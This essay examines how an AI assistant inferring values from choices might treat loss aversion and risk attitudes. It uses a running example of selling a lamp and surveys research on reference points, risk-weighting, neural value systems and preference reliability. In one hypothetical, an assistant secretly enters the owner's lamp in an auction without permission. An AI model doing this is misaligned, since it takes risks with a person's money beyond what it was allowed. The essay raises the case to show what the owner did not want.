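If the person in the example is miserable all evening about the lost €100, that misery seems like a real harm, and a theory of welfare shouldn't exclude it just because the bank balance is unchanged. An assistant could then respect loss aversion to the extent that the owner would feel the loss. If it reported only a monthly total, the owner might never know about an unsold lamp, and the assistant would have little reason to avoid the risk.

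However, people can react strongly to losses without having a high λ. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a study of 166 people in which 94 percent spent more time looking at possible losses than at possible gains, but only about 40 percent made loss-averse choices. Attention isn't a measure of distress, but the study gives us reason not to assume that λ measures how much a loss would hurt.

Correction can also go wrong when the assistant doesn't know a person's own bias. Suppose it assumes that everyone exaggerates losses by a factor of two, but its client is one of the many loss-tolerant people, with λ = 0.8 and ρ = 1. The assistant would conclude that losses really matter to this client only 0.4 times as much as gains. It would then accept for the client a coin flip for +$10 or −$24, which the client would refuse and which loses $7 on average. Because a correction is meant to depart from what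 people choose, the assistant can't use their choices to check whether the correction is right.

### Can it be rational to dislike risk?

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the idea that a rational person's attitude to risk must come entirely from the shape of their utility function. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that people can also reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worse ways things could turn out. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule is

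value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the chance of doing better counts for less, so the person is cautious even if they value every dollar equally.

The pessimist from earlier sections, who gives the worse side of any coin flip twice the weight of the better side, fits this rule with r(p) = p / (2 − p). If this person values every dollar equally, the shop is worth $5 to them, the online listing $6.67 and the auction $6.32, so the assistant should list the lamp online.

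Buchak's rule applies to final outcomes and has no reference point, so it doesn't justify loss aversion as such. But it does make removing λ more dangerous. A learner trained only on choices about mixed coin flips could mistake the pessimist for someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 1. If it then "corrected" λ to 1, it would send the lamp to auction. It would have removed an attitude that Buchak considers rational because it had misidentified that attitude as loss aversion.

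The most serious objection is that people who follow such a rule can change their minds in ways that cost them money. The pessimist values an 80 percent chance of $30 at $20, so they prefer $23 for certain. But when both chances are divided by five, they value a 16 percent chance of $30 at $2.61 and a 20 percent chance of $23 at $2.56, so they now prefer the chance of $30. This reversal is called the common ratio effect.

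Now suppose they have a 20 percent chance of being offered the choice between $23 and the gamble. Before they know whether the offer will come, they want to gamble, and they would pay up to about 5 cents for the assistant to commit them to it. If the offer comes, they want the $23 instead, and they would pay up to $3 to get out of the commitment. Someone who does both has paid to end up where they would have been anyway. The assistant also has to decide whether to follow the instruction from before the offer or the one from after it.

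A pessimist who foresaw this could refuse to pay for the commitment, but would then have to give up the plan they preferred. Philosophers dispute whether that makes them irrational, and experiments can't settle the question. The experiments suggest, though, that confusion is not the whole explanation. In one condition that Bernheim and colleagues tested, the common ratio effect was about as large among people who made no comprehension errors (16 percentage points) as among those who made some (13 points).

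### When a loss is dangerous

Risk-sensitivity theory implies that a starving animal should gamble, but it also gives a practical reason for avoiding losses. In the version Lejarraga and Hertwig describe, an animal with only slightly more energy than it needs to survive the night could die from a loss, while an equal gain would make it only a little safer.

People can be in either position. Suppose the lamp's owner has $15 and needs $10 to get home tonight. Paying the listing fee would leave them with $5 and an even chance that the lamp wouldn't sell, so the assistant should take the shop's offer, even if the owner has no special dislike of losses. Now suppose the owner has $10 and needs $40 for medicine tonight. The shop's offer would leave them with $15, which isn't enough, while an online sale would give them $50. The assistant should list the lamp, even if λ is 2.

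In a passage that Lejarraga and Hertwig quote, Kahneman and Tversky similarly suggest that a person's aversion to losses may rise sharply near the loss that would force them to sell their house. The theory might also help explain why Chapman and colleagues found that loss-tolerant Americans had recently experienced more financial shocks, since people who are short of money sometimes have to take risks.

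The survival model is less general than the examples suggest. As Lejarraga and Hertwig note, Alasdair Houston and colleagues showed that it doesn't hold when an animal can keep feeding during the day or switch between sources of food. An animal that can make up a loss later has less reason to fear it now, as does a person who gets paid tomorrow.

Even where the model holds, it justifies avoiding particular losses, not a general λ of 2. Natural selection may have made people wary of losses because some losses were once fatal, but that doesn't make it wise for someone with plenty in the bank to turn down a good bet that risks only $10. If the assistant knows that its client needs $10 to get home, it should count the harm of being stranded. If it also doubled every loss because λ is 2, it could count that harm twice.

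## What has been proposed besides inferring values from choices?

An assistant that knows its client has λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 still can't tell from the client's choices whether to sell the lamp to the shop or list it online, so it needs other evidence of what the client values. Researchers have looked for this evidence in the brain, in people's feelings, in their judgements of their own mistakes and in their answers to direct questions. Others doubt that there is always a preference to find, or that an assistant should aim at preferences at all.

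### A hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser, who writes about AI risk, suggested that people may have a fairly consistent utility function that other parts of the brain obscure. He drew on a neuroscience theory in which three systems each value the available options. The model-based system plans by predicting what each action would lead to and evaluating the result. The model-free system values actions by how well they have turned out in the past. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone then poisons the cheese, this system still gives the lever its old value. The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and withdrawing from anything unpleasant. Muehlhauser thought that people might, on reflection, endorse only the model-based system's values and regard the other two systems as crude shortcuts.

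Loss aversion seems an obvious thing for such a learner to discard, because avoiding a possible loss resembles Pavlovian withdrawal. Two patients seemed to stop being loss averse after amygdala damage, which would fit this explanation. If risk aversion belonged to the planning system, the assistant would ignore only loss aversion and list the lamp online.

On this view, people who rely more on planning should be less loss averse. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2019), in *Loss Aversion Correlates With the Propensity to Deploy Model-Based Control*, measured both in 117 people. In one task, participants chose between two images. The first led to one pair of images 70 percent of the time and to a different pair 30 percent of the time, and the second had the opposite odds. Participants then picked an image from that pair and might win 10 cents. If a participant chooses the first image, reaches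 its rarer pair and wins, someone who repeats whatever worked will choose the first image again, while a planner will switch to the second because it leads to the winning pair more often.

In another session, the same people made 80 choices about gambles, 20 of which involved only gains. Those who planned more were more loss averse. In one analysis, a person whose loss aversion was one standard deviation above average relied on planning about two-thirds more than the average person, although the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth more to more than double. Risk aversion had no clear relationship with either planning or habit. Solway and colleagues analysed the data in four ways, including one that replaced curvature with a penalty for spread, and found the same pattern each time.

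This is the opposite of what a learner would need to justify discarding loss aversion. It also surprised the researchers, who had expected planning to lower λ, as thinking like a trader does. They considered whether worriers might both plan more and fear losses more, but doubted it because people with generalised anxiety disorder are not unusually loss averse. Reasoning ability is another possible explanation, since Chapman and colleagues found that Americans who scored higher on a reasoning test were more loss averse.

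The study can't show that planning causes loss aversion, and nobody had established how stable the planning measure is over time. The image task also didn't measure the Pavlovian system, so loss aversion could still come from there. Even if it does, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that love and friendship might depend on the two systems the learner discards, which would be a problem for the whole approach. The planning system could also be loss averse itself. It could predict the results of listing the lamp perfectly and still give the lost fee double weight.

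### What if the brain doesn't compute values?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) question whether there is a utility function to uncover. They accept that people can put a value on things when they have to, but argue that most choices don't depend on doing so. A person might instead compare options on one feature and move to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. Such rules can reproduce many of the patterns that prospect theory was designed to explain.

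For example, someone who looks first at the worst outcome will choose D over C, because winning nothing is better than losing $4. A learner that fitted λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 to this choice would predict a switch to C if D's prize fell from $50 to below about $11, but this person would still choose D if the prize were $1.

An agent can also learn without values. Hayden and Niv describe a standard algorithm that adjusts the agent's tendency to take each action. If four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent behaves perfectly, but nobody could recover the value of the juice from those numbers.

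An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv cite, suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to give a reward, and which of another two was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the better option in its own pair. A standard value learner would infer that they preferred small losses to small gains.

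Hayden and Niv's paper is an opinion piece, and they say that a decisive test is still missing. If neurons encode value, they should respond the same way to two 0.05 ml offers of juice together as to one 0.10 ml offer. Even if Hayden and Niv are right, a learner can still use λ and ρ to predict choices. Economists have long treated utility as a description of behaviour, whatever happens in the brain. But if λ only summarises several rules of thumb, there may be no fact about whether the person "really" minds losses twice as much as gains.

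### Feelings and judgements

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes inferring values from feelings. He begins with cases where choices are poor evidence of values. In one test, children point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five and get the two, but it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

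Sotala defines a value as a concept that a person has come to associate with reward, so that thinking of it feels good or bad. A learner would first identify what a person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral approval, and then map the feelings attached to the person's concepts. The map would help in new situations because it contains some of the reasons behind a preference. He also gives more weight to "liking" than to "wanting", since people can crave things they don't enjoy.

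For the lamp's owner, the learner would estimate how losing the $10 fee feels, but Sotala's method gives two answers. The owner may dread the loss beforehand and hardly notice it afterwards. If the learner uses the feeling attached to the idea of losing money, it will sell to the shop. But Sotala also says that a learner in doubt could estimate how rewarding the person would find life in the resulting situation, and on that basis it would list the lamp online. Anticipation and experience could easily differ in loss aversion, and also in caution over gains if most of the discomfort comes from waiting to hear the result.

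Feelings also change with circumstances. Sotala gives the example of someone walking alone at night who suddenly finds a familiar route unpleasant. He treats this as a sign that feelings track value, as they should when the danger is real. But a learner would still have to decide whether to trust the owner's feelings on a calm morning or after a bad day. Sotala says the framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also says it favours liking over wanting only as a preliminary guess.

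Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, has proposed making the necessary assumptions openly. His method starts from the judgements people make in their own mental models of the world. If someone thinks that one outcome would be better than another, that an action was a mistake or that a person should be feared, the learner records a partial preference. It also records meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. It ignores preferences that arise only in unreasonable situations, such as under the influence of drugs, and combines the rest into one utility function, giving more weight to those the person holds more strongly.

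This treats the two accounts of a loss-averse person differently, although both fit the same choices. Take someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 1 who refuses a coin flip for +$15 or −$10. If they think the refusal is prudent, the learner keeps their loss aversion. If they think "I'm silly about small losses", the learner reduces it. The bet becomes worth taking once λ falls below 1.5, so the advice changes only if the learner removes more than half of the extra weight on losses. Armstrong concedes that the choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary.

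Armstrong adds most preferences together, but he treats those about what kind of person one wants to be differently. If listing the lamp scores 10 for money and 1 for "I'm not a gambler", while the shop scores 4 and 5, adding the scores favours the listing by 11 to 9. Armstrong would instead use something close to the lowest score, which favours the shop by 4 to 1. This rule needs a zero point for each preference, which he takes partly from how the person sees the status quo, so the utility function includes a reference point by design. He also relies on something like loss aversion to keep the results acceptable. He thinks most people would find losing something precious forever far worse than missing an equally large improvement, and he wants the final utility function to reflect that.

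Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that a system built from them could lock in moral errors. Armstrong replies that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. That may help, but someone would still have to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong most fears that the project will become a series of patches that ends only when he can't think of any more.

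### Asking about risk separately

A simpler approach is to ask people about their attitude to risk and treat the answer separately from their goals. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two people who agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another and that they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the better one. One takes the chance and the other books the worse restaurant. To serve them both, an assistant would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes and the odds.

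Whether the assistant should copy a person's attitude to risk depends partly on its job. If it acts as the person's representative, Clatterbuck and colleagues think it should normally be as cautious as that person. If it is more a tool for getting results, its developers may have good reason to set the level of caution themselves. The answer also depends on why the person is cautious. For example, the assistant might secretly enter the lamp in the auction and win the owner $300. If the owner is cautious only as a strategy for getting money, they have lost nothing. But if they dislike having risks taken with their money, the assistant has done something they didn't want, even though it worked.

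Measuring risk attitudes is difficult. In a common method, used by Holt and Laury in 2002, people choose between a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10 to 100 percent over ten choices. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the risky gamble at 50 percent, and someone with ρ = 0.7 switches at 60 percent. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than with hypothetical money, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Different methods also rank different people as the most cautious, so a learner can't correct for the method by adding a constant to everyone's score.

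Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend using records of real behaviour, or asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, rather than relying on hypothetical gambles. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, questions of this kind gave fairly reliable results. Attitudes to risk in different parts of life, such as driving and finance, had correlations of about 0.5, and a single factor accounted for about 60 percent of the variation. An assistant could use the answer to choose a starting profile, then adjust it after observing what the person does. It might initially send a very cautious traveller to the airport six hours before a flight and a very bold one an hour before.

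Having only one scale is a problem for a person with conflicting attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on a kind of risk aversion they describe as caring more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about gaining the best, and they say a risk-neutral person gives equal weight to equal gains and losses. That definition conflates loss aversion and risk aversion. Someone who makes both of the American majority choices, accepting the +$10 or −$12 flip but refusing to gamble for $15, could reasonably describe themselves as a 3 or a 7. Either answer would make the assistant get one of those choices wrong.

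The same confusion may make gambles look less useful than they are. Holt and Laury's gambles contain no losses, so they don't measure λ. In Chapman and colleagues' survey, which used real payments, λ predicted people's real-life behavior much better than their caution over gains did. Asking people two questions, one about risking money they already have and one about giving up a sure gain, might work better than asking one.

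### Checking that there is a preference

All of these methods assume that people's answers express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this assumption before considering how to combine the answers. They sort responses into four kinds. A genuine preference is fairly stable. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view, and a measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as a misunderstanding.

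In two datasets with 100-point scales, some people rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, they differed by that much in 36 percent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

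Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content. They judged 57 percent to be non-attitudes and 32 percent to be constructed preferences, with only one case of a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. These percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most feedback is empty. The classification also relied on judgement. For example, the researchers assumed that there was nothing to have a preference about when the content was a greeting.

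In PluriHarms, the harm scores from the more consistent half of the raters averaged 13.2 points higher than those from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two groups, although the paper presents it as the effect of the removal. If the groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, the removal would raise the overall average by about half as much. The scale may also explain part of the gap, because a person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

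Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment, in reply to the objection that a richer model of noise could handle them all. Someone who chooses D over C 75 percent of the time may have a weak preference, which is worth learning, or may have no view and a habit of choosing the option on the right. The noisy-rational model would assign the same utilities and the same β in either case. Repeating a few questions with the options in a different order would be enough to distinguish the two. It is still unknown whether filtering responses this way produces better reward models.

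These checks would remove some bad data about a loss-averse person, but they can't show whether loss aversion is a mistake. A person who always refuses a gamble to win $15 or lose $10, however it is worded, passes all of them, whether the refusal expresses a value or a lifelong error. The checks could also count real features of prospect theory as faults. One is the framing effect, in which people gamble more when the sure option is described as a loss. Ghafouri and colleagues would call that a constructed preference and advise caution in using it. But if the reference point is part of what people care about, changing the wording changes something that matters to them.

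### Standards for the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose replacing preferences as the main target of alignment. They argue that people build preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They also reinterpret the comparisons developers already collect. Annotators who say which of two responses follows the instructions better are judging how good it is as a response of that kind, not what would be good for themselves.

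Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe human decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options in several ways, weighs those evaluations against one another if they can, and then decides. Sometimes the second step fails. Someone who owns their grandmother's lamp may be unable to say whether keeping it is better or worse than selling it for $50, and raising the offer to $55 may not help. If they chose each option equally often at $50, a noisy-rational learner would infer that the lamp was worth exactly $50 to them and predict that the extra $5 would make them favour selling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to recognise when a person can't compare the options, so that they don't assume a preference the person hasn't formed.

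Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list loss aversion among the systematic departures that noisy-rational models miss. They suggest assuming that people's errors come from sensible ways of saving time and mental effort, an idea called resource rationality. A learner that assumed this would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought, and would treat a hasty refusal of a gamble to win $15 or lose $10 as a possible shortcut. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this may avoid the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It does so by adding an assumption about which errors people make, but loss aversion may not fit that assumption well. In Solway and colleagues' study, people who planned more did not show less loss aversion, as they should have if it were a way to avoid the effort of planning.

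A good human agent doesn't need to know whether a client's loss aversion is a mistake. The agent would explain that the online listing could cost the lamp's owner $10, ask before risking the money, and refuse to stake the owner's fare home. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise favours finding out what people mean over correcting their preferences for bias. In its example, an assistant asked about health would check whether the user wanted vitality and joy or simply a longer life. Similar questions could reveal whether the lamp's owner was worried about rent or just hated waste.

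Critics who share the complaint about preferences disagree about where the standards should come from. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects negotiation as the basis and proposes a fixed minimum set of commitments, while acknowledging that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. Such a minimum might forbid an assistant to gamble away someone's rent, but it would offer little guidance on a $10 listing fee. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a position closer to that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. An assistant following such standards could protect a loss-averse client from a bet they want or place one they would refuse.

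Standards also don't remove the need to measure λ and ρ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Selling an ordinary lamp is that kind of task. If the assistant can't reach the owner, its standards need a default level of caution. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention an argument by Buchak that anyone acting for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. An assistant that followed this rule might well sell all ten lamps to the shop, even though listing them would earn three times as much on average.
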